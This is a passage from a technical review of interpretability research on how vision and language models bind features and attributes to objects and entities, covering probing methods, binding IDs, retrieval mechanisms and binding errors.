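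The models then described scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional objects. They made more errors when a scene had more triplets, and when it had more objects. However, the error score was the edit distance between the true description and the model's, which counts missed objects and misread colours as well as illusory conjunctions. In a separate counting task, accuracy was lowest when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference too, but swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so those errors cannot be illusory conjunctions.

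GPT-4v listed features more accurately when it was shown fewer objects at once. It listed all the features of three pairs of objects correctly in 85 percent of trials when the pairs were in one image, and in 100 percent when each pair had its own image.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, varied both factors in one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The model saw a grid of objects with a caption describing all but one, and had to describe the missing one:

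| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The first column reflects feature sharing as well as load, because the larger grid had 16 objects but only nine colours and nine shapes, so some objects had to share features. Still, sharing more features lowered accuracy at both grid sizes.

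The last column comes from an experiment on the cause of these errors. Qwen2-VL first finds the position of the missing object, then uses that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. When Assouel and colleagues swapped the position components of two objects in the attention keys, the model reported the other object's colour with an efficacy of 93 to 99 percent. The position signal was weaker in scenes where objects shared many features. Replacing it with the average signal from scenes with few shared features recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A weak position signal causes many of these errors, but Assouel and colleagues do not know what weakens it.

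Newer models still make the error in ordinary photographs. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 9,580 questions about groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as what colour the leftmost car was. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave an answer that belonged to another object in the group 5.8 percent of the time, Qwen3-VL-Plus 9.3 percent, and five open models 14 to 34 percent. Between 77 and 85 percent of these misattributions came from an adjacent object. Because most groups had only three members, another object chosen at random would be adjacent about 60 percent of the time, which weakens the evidence Xu and colleagues see here for competition between neighbours.

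### Overlap between concept vectors

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the objects' codes overlap inside a model. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They made images of single objects in every combination of six colours and six shapes, each in 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the vectors the model computed for the object and removed the part common to all images, which left one concept vector per combination. In all three models, concept vectors were more similar for objects that shared a colour or shape than for objects that shared neither.

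These vectors affect what the models report. Removing the "red" vector from a photograph's activations and adding a proportional amount of the "blue" vector made the models name the new colour in 85 to 96 percent of cases.

Savietto and colleagues then gave the models a search task with 2 to 40 distractors. For each image they took the highest cosine between the target's concept vector and that of any distractor. Accuracy fell as this cosine rose, with the following correlations:

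| Model | Scenes with the target | Scenes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| InternVL2.5 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.97 | −0.69 |

The correlations are between averages over groups of trials, so they overstate how well the cosine predicts a single answer. The cosines also cluster by whether two objects share a feature, so any difficulty that comes with feature sharing would produce much the same correlation, whatever its mechanism. A stronger test would compare distractors that all share one feature with the target but differ in cosine.

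Leakage between similar codes does not fully explain the errors either. A partly matching distractor should raise the target's score whether or not the target is present. That would explain the false alarms in scenes without the target, but it should also make misses rarer in scenes with the target, and misses became more common. Something else must weaken the target's own signal or add noise to it.

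### Attention to partly matching objects

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on scenes with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors had the target's colour, a third had its shape and a third had neither. The model's attention went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target.

They had already checked whether the model uses a compositional code, in which objects with a common feature have partly similar vectors, or a conjunctive code, in which every combination of features has an unrelated vector. The measured similarities between the vectors for 16 coloured letters correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. The compositional pattern was also the better fit for LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 and 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 and 0.46).

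These two findings suggest how a false attribution could arise. When the target is a green T, both a green L and a red T match half of the query. A head that attends to both writes "green", "L", "red" and "T" into the same vector, which then contains every feature of the target even if no green T is present. If a green T is present, attention to the distractors leaves less for it, so the model may miss it. This would explain both kinds of error, but it is an inference, because Haputhanthri and colleagues averaged attention over images and did not compare right answers with wrong ones.

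They also trained the model to deal with one object at a time. One version learned to answer directly, and the other learned to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. Both learned from 2,000 scenes and were almost perfect on scenes with a single target. When the test scenes contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that wrote coordinates remained accurate. The version that answered directly had evidently learned a shortcut that worked for one target. Writing coordinates also shifted attention from the distractors to the target.

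### Measuring binding information

Accuracy depends on the task and on the reader, so it does not directly measure how much binding a vector contains. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define a quantity that does. Let Z be a network's representation of a scene, and let O be a list with a 1 for every type of object in the scene, such as "red square", and a 0 for every type not in it. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about this list in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of Z. The binding information is the difference:

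I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

Some of this information concerns only features. Knowing that nothing in the scene is green, for example, rules out every green object. Let F be the list of features present. Since O determines F, the information about O splits into a part about F and a remainder, which is the binding information conditioned on features:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

A vector that recorded only which colours and shapes occur would score zero on this second measure.

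Nobody can compute H(O | Z) directly for a real network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe that assigns a probability to each possible list. The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true list. This loss equals H(O | Z) plus a penalty for falling short of the ideal reader, so it is never lower than H(O | Z). Subtracting the loss from H(O) therefore gives a minimum for the binding information, and a better probe can only raise that minimum. The conditioned estimate is not guaranteed to be a minimum, because it also subtracts the feature information, which is estimated with another probe. If that probe is poor, the binding information looks larger than it is.

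The main test used images of 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Each combination had its own probe, which judged whether that combination was present, given the answers for the combinations before it. The probes' losses were then summed. H(O) was 39.9 bits and H(F) was 7.0 bits.

The network was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer. Such a network divides an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, called a spatial token, along with one summary token for the whole image. A quadratic probe on the summary token had a loss of 22.0 bits, so it recovered 39.9 − 22.0 = 17.9 bits. The full results were:

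| Vectors read | Probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovered only 1.5 bits more. If the deep network recovered nearly all the binding information in the summary token, then that token contains less than half of the total, and a quadratic probe can recover nearly all of that portion. The spatial tokens together contain almost all of the binding information.

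The linear result is hard to explain by crosstalk. The summary token has 1,024 components, enough to give each of the 64 combinations its own direction. If the token were a sum of such directions, a trained linear probe could cancel the overlaps and read every combination. But the probe recovered almost nothing beyond features. Either the token does not store bindings in the additive form assumed in the crosstalk theory, or it stores them that way too weakly for the probe to detect.

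A more restricted quadratic probe hints at the actual form. It extracts one vector for the colour and another for the shape, takes their inner product, and uses the same colour vector for every red object. With a sixth of the parameters, it recovered only 2.4 bits less than the full quadratic probe. A code that recorded where each colour and each shape occurs would produce this result, because the inner product of the "red" and "square" maps would be large when the two coincide. Huang and colleagues do not identify the code, so this is only one possibility.

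### Probes on pooled vectors

Many probes read a single vector for a whole image, either the summary token or the average of the spatial tokens. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained several probes on the same frozen encoder, SigLIP, to name the colour and shape of a small target among 10 to 50 distractors, with six possible answers. For the main test, they swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which kept the counts of colours and shapes the same, and required the right answer both before and after the swap.

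| Vector read by the probe | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| Summary vector | 3.2% |
| Average of all 729 spatial tokens | 3.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 93.5% |
| Average over the target's true location | 99.3% |

Independent guessing would score 2.8 percent. A probe on a plain sum of features would score zero, because it would give the same answer both times, and that answer could be right only once. All the probes were at least 99.6 percent accurate when the target appeared alone, so the encoder represented the colours and shapes themselves reliably.

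Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. If a swap changes M of N tokens, the average moves only M/N as far as those tokens do, or about 0.5 percent as far for a target that overlaps four of 729 patches. The smaller signal is a problem because the other objects also contribute to the average, and the variation in their contributions from scene to scene does not shrink equally. With 10 to 19 distractors, this irrelevant variation in the averaged vector was 7 times as large as the effect of a swap, and with 40 or more it was 15 times as large. With learned attention, the ratio stayed near 0.3.

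One would expect crosstalk to produce a growing ratio, but a shortcut also contributed to the errors. Every scene contained one to three distractors in the target's colour, so a probe could often guess the colour by counting. Increasing those distractors from one to three raised the accuracy of the probe on averaged tokens by 15 points. Adding distractors with the other possible target shape lowered it by 25 points. Such counting gives no benefit in the swap test, which partly explains why scores fell nearly to chance.

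The results followed the same order in photographs, where the probes predicted the colours of two objects of the same kind. They got both right in about 4 percent of cases with a pooled vector, 17 percent with attention guided by the question, and 33 percent with the true location.

When a linear probe on a pooled vector assigns a colour to the wrong object, the network may still represent the binding correctly in its spatial tokens. To check, a researcher can train a quadratic probe on the same vector and another probe that selects tokens before averaging them. If only the token-selecting probe succeeds, pooling has lost the binding or obscured it with information about the other objects. If the quadratic probe also succeeds, the binding survives pooling in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

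### Errors by the model and errors by the probe

The studies by Campbell and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues measured models' answers, while the experiments on DINOv2 and SigLIP measured only what probes could decode. Savietto and colleagues measured both. On images like those in their search task, probes that used attention to select tokens detected colour-shape combinations with 98.0 to 99.9 percent accuracy. The vision-language models received the same image tokens but still made errors, which increased with distractor similarity. Most of those errors must therefore arise later, when the language part of the model compares the image with the question.

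Linear probes on the average of the same tokens were only 73 to 89 percent accurate, where chance is 50 percent. The tokens contained the answer, so these errors came from the readout. Even this accuracy overstates how much binding the average preserves. In some images without the target, no object had the target's colour or shape, so a probe could rule the target out from features alone.

An accurate probe may also decode information that the model does not use in that form. Savietto and colleagues used the weights of their attention probes to replace one object with another in the models' activations, but the models' answers changed as intended in at most 2 percent of trials. When they used the averaged concept vectors instead, the answers changed as intended in 36 to 78 percent. Huang and colleagues caution that their measure covers what a probe can decode, whether or not the model uses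 it.

### From images to text

The warning about pooling probably applies to text too, since averaging over a passage also combines the tokens of several agents. The numbers are less likely to transfer. A linear probe on DINOv2's summary token recovered almost no binding beyond features, but Dawlah and colleagues' linear probe on the last token of a sentence recovered who did what to whom almost perfectly for familiar noun pairs. It is unclear whether the results differ because the sentences had two participants while the images had 18 objects, or because the two kinds of network are trained on different tasks.

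An object in a picture has its own location and usually its own tokens, whereas the facts about an agent in a story may be scattered over many sentences, and one token may combine facts about several agents. However, Assouel and colleagues note that the position signals in Qwen2-VL resemble the identifiers that text-only language models attach to an entity and its attributes.

Training on images may change how a model binds attributes to entities. According to *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), small models trained only on text kept track of pairs by position, while those also trained on images copied the attribute to the entity's token. In the Qwen family, linear probes read an object's colour at that token more accurately in vision-language models than in their text-only counterparts. A probe placed on an entity's name could therefore detect a binding in the vision-language version of a model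 but miss the same binding in the text-only version.

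## How language models store who has what

Crosstalk requires several agent-goal pairs in one vector, but a language model does not have to store them that way. It has a vector for every token, so it can store each goal at the word that names it and add a label showing which agent the goal belongs to. Experiments that edit activations suggest that models mostly keep pairs at separate tokens and use labels to link the members of each pair, but that the labels can be too similar to tell apart reliably.

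### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the model LLaMA-30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a binding ID, a label that it adds to the activations of both members. If Alice wants to delete the records and Bob wants to keep them, the vectors would be:

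| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
| Alice | *alice* + *e*₁ |
| delete | *delete* + *g*₁ |
| Bob | *bob* + *e*₂ |
| keep | *keep* + *g*₂ |

The first ID consists of *e*₁, which marks the agent, and *g*₁, which marks the goal. To answer a question about Alice, the model reads the ID at her name, finds the goal with the matching ID, and copies that goal into its answer. The ID depends on which pair it marks, not on the words in the pair.

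Feng and Steinhardt tested this by exchanging the IDs while leaving the words alone. They averaged the activations of the first attribute over many texts and did the same for the second. The particular countries cancelled out, so the difference between the averages was roughly *g*₂ − *g*₁. Adding this difference at the first attribute and subtracting it at the second should exchange their IDs. They then did the same for the entities, and repeated every test with random vectors of the same length. The table gives the model's accuracy, judged by the original text:

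| IDs exchanged | First entity | Second entity | With random vectors (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | |
| Attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Entities | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 |

There were only two possible answers, so an accuracy near zero means the model almost always gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the right answers because each entity's ID matched its own attribute's ID again.

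The IDs depend little on what a text is about. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs and replaced them with ones measured in other tasks. Accuracy was 0.71 with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with IDs from the original task and about chance (0.31) with random vectors. Every large enough model in the Pythia and LLaMA families used such IDs, although models relied on a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

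Whether a network learns binding IDs seems to depend more on its training data than on its architecture. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs and a query. Swapping the IDs reversed the answer in 100 percent of trials, both in a transformer and in a plain network without attention. A network has less need for IDs when it can infer the answer from the words themselves. The reversal rate fell to 44 percent when each word always filled the same role in training, and to 23 percent when the vocabulary had only five words.

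Binding by addition works only because each pair has its own tokens. In the swapped sentence, *delete* has *g*₂ and *keep* has *g*₁. The four vectors add up to the same total for both sentences:

*alice* + *bob* + *delete* + *keep* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *g*₁ + *g*₂

If this were all the model stored, a probe on the average of the tokens could not be used to determine who wants what. A probe on the word "delete" alone could detect *g*₁, but *g*₁ only indicates that deletion belongs to the first pair. If Alice came first in all of the probe's training texts, the probe would appear to identify her when it was only detecting the order.

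Retrieval can also fail when IDs are too close together. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the original IDs of two pairs and added new ones at varying distances from each other. When the new IDs were far apart, the model answered reliably, even with IDs it would never have produced itself. When they were close, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, which is chance for two answers. Similarity between IDs limits retrieval much as the role similarity ρ limits unbinding, even though the model never adds the two pairs together.

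### An ordered line and a grid

With more pairs, the IDs have an order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations of the box names. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the text mentioned them. The researchers call this information the ordering ID and found it in several other model families.

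They then moved the activation of the first box along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two, that it contained the map. In a list of agents, the same edit would give Alice Bob's goal after one step and the third agent's goal after two.

Dai and colleagues print the answers for three texts with six steps each. Of these 18 answers, 15 were the intended object and three were its immediate neighbour. In the first text, the third step produced "map" again instead of "coat". Dai and colleagues attribute these misses to each place in the order occupying a range along the direction, so that a step may stay within one range or jump over the next. They chose the texts as illustrations, so these counts do not give a general error rate.

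An agent can also have several attributes. Suppose that Alice wants to delete the records but was told to copy them, while Bob wants to keep them but was told to move them:

| | 1: wants to | 2: was told to |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Alice | delete | copy |
| 2: Bob | keep | move |

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B represent such a table as a grid. They fitted a linear regression to predict the row and column of each attribute, such as "copy", from the activation at that attribute. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit in texts of several sentences, across five subject areas. When plotted along the two main directions, the attributes formed rows and columns.

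To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked analogy questions like "Alice is to copy as Bob is to what?" They think the model gets the column from "copy" and the row from "Bob", combines them into a cell, and retrieves the attribute stored there, "move". Shifting the column index at the example word, here "copy", lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the next column. They also moved the activation of a stored attribute to thousands of points across the grid. The model's score for that attribute was highest in its own cell and declined smoothly toward the borders. Changes of similar strength in random directions had little effect.

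Relations with similar meanings have similar positions in this subspace. In texts where Bob worked as a coach and an editor but disliked being a guard or a student, the vectors for coach and editor were similar, as were those for guard and student. By the same logic, "wants to" may be closer to "plans to" than to "was told to", which would make a person's wishes easier to confuse with their plans than with orders they were given.

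The grid also shifts between subject areas. A regression fitted to one area often predicted the indices poorly in another until Dai and colleagues corrected for the shift. An uncorrected probe could therefore give the wrong row or column in a new kind of text, even without crosstalk.

If a model superposed its pairs and used these IDs as roles, 20 agents with IDs in five dimensions would produce squared crosstalk averaging at least three times the squared signal, by the bound for K roles in m dimensions. The true figure may be lower, because the regression finds only the directions that best predict an index, and the IDs may also differ in other directions. This crosstalk does not arise if the pairs stay at separate tokens.

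### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

An ordering ID is enough to retrieve an answer from a short list, but not from a long one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other signals. Take a text with four agents: Alice wants to delete the records, Bob wants to keep them, Carol wants to copy them, and Dan wants to move them. A model could find Dan's goal in three ways:

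- **Positional.** Dan belongs to the fourth pair, so the model retrieves the goal of the fourth pair.
- **Lexical.** The word "move" has a copy of the name "Dan" stored with it, so the model looks for the goal stored with "Dan".
- **Reflexive.** An earlier step has already found a pointer to the word "move", and the model follows it.

The model needs the reflexive signal to answer questions such as "Who wants to move the records?" Attention only works backward in the text, so the model cannot store "move" at the earlier word "Dan". It creates a pointer to "Dan" at that word, copies the pointer forward to "move", and retrieves it from there when answering the question.

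In an ordinary text the three signals agree, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts that separate them. In the example, the second text would be "Bob wants to delete the records, Alice wants to copy them, Carol wants to keep them, and Dan wants to move them. What does Alice want?" The researchers take the activation at the last token of this text, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patch it into a run on the original text with its question about Dan. The answer then shows which signal the model followed:

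| Signal | Information in the patched activation | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second pair | keep |
| Lexical | Alice | delete |
| Reflexive | pointer to "copy" | copy |
| None of these | | move |

They ran this kind of test on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and on ten tasks, though they ran all ten tasks on only two of the models. In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it explained only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. For those middle groups, the lexical signal was stronger when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive signal was stronger when the answer came first.

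Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the patched activation already contained the answer, which would have been a simpler explanation for the reflexive result. They used second texts whose answer did not appear in the original, such as one in which Alice wanted to encrypt the records. The model did not give the absent word as its answer, so the patch must have contained a pointer with no target in the original text. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give the absent word.

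They summed up the findings in a formula for the score of each candidate i:

score(i) = *w*_pos · N(i; *i*_P, σ²) + *w*_lex · [i = *i*_L] + *w*_ref · [i = *i*_R]

The numbers *i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R identify the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to, and the *w* terms are the signals' fitted strengths. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group its signal points to and 0 for all others, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single candidate. N is a bell curve centred on *i*_P, and its width σ is larger in the middle of the list.

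For Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A purely positional account with no blur scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all candidates as equally likely. Replacing only the bell curve with a single sharp peak lowered the similarity to about 0.85, so the blur is part of the model's behaviour.

### Confusion between neighbours

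When the positional signal in these experiments led to a wrong group, that group was usually close to the right one. In the middle of the list, many answers matched none of the three predictions exactly, and these answers became rarer with distance from the position in the patched activation. If they had been spread evenly over the other 19 groups, only about 10 percent would have fallen on the two immediate neighbours. The three missed steps in the box experiment by Dai and colleagues also all landed on a neighbour.

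Gur-Arieh and colleagues obtained the same pattern when they removed the words that the lexical and reflexive signals pointed to. The model then had only the positional signal, and its answers spread around the indicated position. They also trained linear probes to read a group's position from the activations. The first and last groups were easy to identify, but those in the middle overlapped. The overlap grew as the list lengthened from 5 groups to 20, and filler text increased it further. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

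All this describes the positional signal when neither the lexical nor the reflexive signal supports it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made it agree with either one, the model consistently gave the right answer. In one test, the model was 98 percent accurate before any intervention. Neighbour errors should therefore be much rarer in ordinary use than in the patched runs.

The middle may be harder because of the geometry of the IDs. An attention head scores each token by the inner product of its key with the query. If the IDs in the keys lay on a straight line, the scores would rise or fall steadily along it, so the highest score would always be at one end and no query could select an item in the middle. The IDs must therefore lie on a curve.

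Suppose 20 IDs are evenly spaced along a quarter of a circle of radius 1, and the query is a vector of length 1 in the same plane. The best query for a middle item points straight at it and gives it a score of 1, but its neighbours score 0.9966, so it leads by only 0.0034. A query for the first item can point well past the end of the arc, which puts that item 0.083 ahead of the second, a lead about 24 times as large. Real IDs need not form such an arc, but closely spaced points on any smooth curve are easier to single out at the ends.

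Labels can overlap in the comparison between query and key without causing errors. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained single attention heads to find an item by matching two labels. Heads with enough dimensions for both labels kept them separate, while heads with too few stored them in superposition, so that parts of one label interacted with parts of the other. Accuracy was still 99 percent when the labels were lists of +1s and −1s, which are either identical or clearly different. It fell to about 85 percent with eight-dimensional heads and labels made of continuous values, which can be arbitrarily close. They applied the same analysis to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B and found that the binding signals also occupy small subspaces of the queries and keys.

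### When the bindings change

Suppose Alice and Bob swap goals partway through the text. A model could update its record immediately by giving *keep* the first ID and *delete* the second, or it could leave the record unchanged and account for the swap only when it is asked a question.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports evidence for the second strategy in two Gemma and two Llama models. In the test texts, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T, and then the contents of R and S are swapped. Patching the activation at the end of the swap sentence affected the answer less than patching the activation at the point of answering. Information about the sock also reached the answer from the word's original place in the text, without passing through an updated record of Box R.

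For Alice and Bob, retrieval would work like this:

1. The question names Alice, whose ID is 1.
2. Attention heads use the swap sentence to replace ID 1 with ID 2.
3. At the answer position, another group of heads looks for the goal with ID 2.
4. A last group attends to "keep", still at its original place, and copies it into the answer.

In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to produce most of this behaviour. With all other heads replaced by their average output, the model was 89 percent accurate, compared with 100 percent for the full model and 34 percent for random sets of 38 heads.

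Oh and Demberg then shifted the IDs inside the heads that do the looking up. If these heads match the ID in a query against the IDs in the keys, shifting either one should redirect their attention, and shifting both should cancel out. The table shows how often the strongest attention moved from the original ID to the intended one:

| ID shifted in | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 47% | 6% |
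| Keys | 31% | 36% |
| Both | 12% | 27% |
| Random direction | 6% | 12% |

Gemma 2 9B behaved as predicted. In Llama, shifting the keys produced most of the effect, and shifting the query as well did not cancel it. The two model families appear to implement a similar strategy differently, so a method that locates the IDs in one may miss them in the other.

This strategy leaves outdated pairings in the text's activations. After the exchange, the word "delete" would still have Alice's original ID. A probe at that word might indicate that Alice wants to delete the records, even though the model correctly answers that she now wants to keep them.

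In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked directly for an up-to-date record of where objects are. In their texts, objects enter, leave and move between seven boxes, and the last sentence asks about one box. They trained two kinds of linear probe on the final token. One predicted which box contained a given object, and the other predicted only whether the object was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first kind was less than 30 percent accurate in CodeLlama-13B, where chance is about 12 percent, and the second was nearly 90 percent accurate, where chance is 50 percent. This suggests that the final token contains the answer to the question but no complete record that a linear probe can read. Tang and colleagues also found no sign of step-by-step updating across layers.

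Putting a new object into a box works much like an initial description and uses the same subspace for its position. Removal works differently. The model attaches a "remove tag" to the object's word, and the tag that affects the answer does not specify the box. This causes no trouble if every object occurs in only one box, but Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations. The examples below translate them into to-do lists, and the percentages show how often the model wrongly left the item out:

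| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete" is on Alice's list, the text removes it from Bob's, and the question is about Alice | 84% | 49% |
| "Delete" is on both lists, the text removes it from Bob's, and the question is about Alice | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes "delete" from Alice's list and adds it to Bob's, and the question is about Bob | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the tag restored the missing item in 59 to 74 percent of the failures. The tag contains no information about whose item to remove, so these failures are not crosstalk, even though they involve two lists and get an item's owner wrong. Making the agents' IDs more distinct would not help.

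Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe recovered some of the obligations that models got wrong on ordinary lists. But when a later instruction had overwritten an obligation, the probe was only about as accurate on the model's wrong answers as guessing among the obligations in the text. One would expect this if the model does not store the new pairing anywhere before it answers.

### How many pairs share a vector

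These mechanisms keep the load per vector low. In a list of 20 agents, each goal is stored at its own word with one ID and perhaps its agent's name, so K at that word is about 1 rather than 20. At the final token, the model mainly needs information about the agent in the question. The random-code formula would predict almost no errors for either vector.

Models recall pairs less accurately as lists grow. Ravulapalli and Chadha (*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, 2026) gave 30 open models of up to 12 billion parameters a list of pairs, a block of irrelevant tokens and a question about one pair. They recorded the number of pairs at which each model's accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy on a single pair. In the 29 models that could recall a single pair, this number ranged from 3 to 24, the longest list tested.

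Larger models did not always do better. The threshold stayed between 3 and 6 in the Pythia family from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. In a finer measurement on models of up to about 3 billion parameters, accuracy declined gradually as the list grew, and doubling the model's size raised the number of pairs at the midpoint by about 77 percent on average.

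Crosstalk would produce a gradual decline with load, but crosstalk in a random code that uses the whole residual stream cannot explain these limits. Even the small Pythia models have far more dimensions than such a code would need for six pairs, and the larger models have wider streams but no higher threshold. A shortage of distinguishable IDs or a failure to use them fits better, though Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their geometric measurements do not establish a mechanism.

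Some failures occur even later, when the right pairing has reached the final token but the model still gives a different answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues used a probe to decode an obligation at that token. Whenever the decoded obligation differed from the model's answer, they pushed the activation toward the decoded obligation. They did not give the probe the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average and by 43 in Pythia-1.4B. Pushing in random directions repaired far fewer errors.

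The load rises when a model gathers several pairs at one token, as Bogdan and Lindsey found for the traits of neighbouring characters, or when a researcher averages the tokens before probing. Belief tracking may use the same mechanism, since *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites evidence that Llama 3 70B links characters, objects and states through ordering IDs. If a model used such IDs as roles to store several pairs in one vector, agents mentioned next to each other would have the most similar roles. Crosstalk would then be strongest between neighbours, as confusion between the IDs is at retrieval.

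## What probes recover when several entities are present

Language models mostly store each entity-attribute pair at its own tokens, so a probe usually reads a vector that contains only one strong binding. But attention also copies facts forward, so a token in Bob's description can hold a record of Alice too. Experiments on such tokens show that a suitable probe can often read the two records separately. When a probe names the wrong owner, most of the causes researchers have identified so far are not crosstalk.

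### Two characters at one full stop

Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or organized. They recorded Qwen3-32B's residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the four full stops of every description, which gave 32 vectors per prompt.

They then trained a probe to name, at each full stop, the trait of every character introduced so far. At the third character's full stops, it has to name three traits from the same vector. An ordinary linear probe cannot do this, because it has one set of weights and so gives one answer. The multi-slot probe has several sets, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much to use each slot. For an activation vector *h*, it works as follows:

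1. Each slot k multiplies *h* by its weights *W*ₖ, which gives a score for each of the 15 traits.
2. The router for character e multiplies *h* by its own weights and turns the results into shares α that sum to 1.
3. The probe adds up the slots' scores in those shares, Σ αₖ *W*ₖ*h*, and converts the totals into a probability for each trait.

Training adjusts the slots and routers together, and the researchers did not assign a task to any slot. Even so, one slot came to read the character whose description contains the full stop, and another came to read the character before. These are the current-entity and prior-entity slots. Average accuracy on new prompts rose with the number of slots:

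| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

These averages look low because many of the questions concern characters from much earlier in the list. The four-slot probe recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Its accuracy fell steeply for characters further back, except for the first, whose trait remained readable deep into the list.

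Accuracy rises from one slot to two by about as much as it would if the probe could read a second character. Of the questions, 22 percent concern the current character and 19 percent concern the previous one. If the traits were drawn independently, a probe that always named the current character's trait would be right 27 percent of the time, including cases where the character asked about happens to share that trait. Reading the previous character's trait as well would raise that to 46 percent.

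As a check on the router, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate linear probe for every combination of full stop and character. These probes showed the same pattern, with an average accuracy of 50.3 percent.

The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. At the assistant's tokens, the prior-entity slot contained the character the user had just described, and at the user's tokens it contained the character the assistant had just described. The slots therefore depend on order rather than on the speaker. The result was the same when the user and the assistant described themselves.

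### Separate directions and crosstalk

The weights of the current-entity and prior-entity slots have a correlation of only 0.11. If the stored directions were equally distinct, a plain readout of Bob's trait would pick up about a tenth of Alice's. That is far too little to change the highest-scoring trait when the vector holds two records of similar strength.

The slots also arrange the traits differently. Bogdan and Lindsey measured how similar each pair of traits is within each slot, and the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.34. The prior-entity slot is therefore not simply a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, and any leak between them may differ from trait to trait, as it can under matrix binding.

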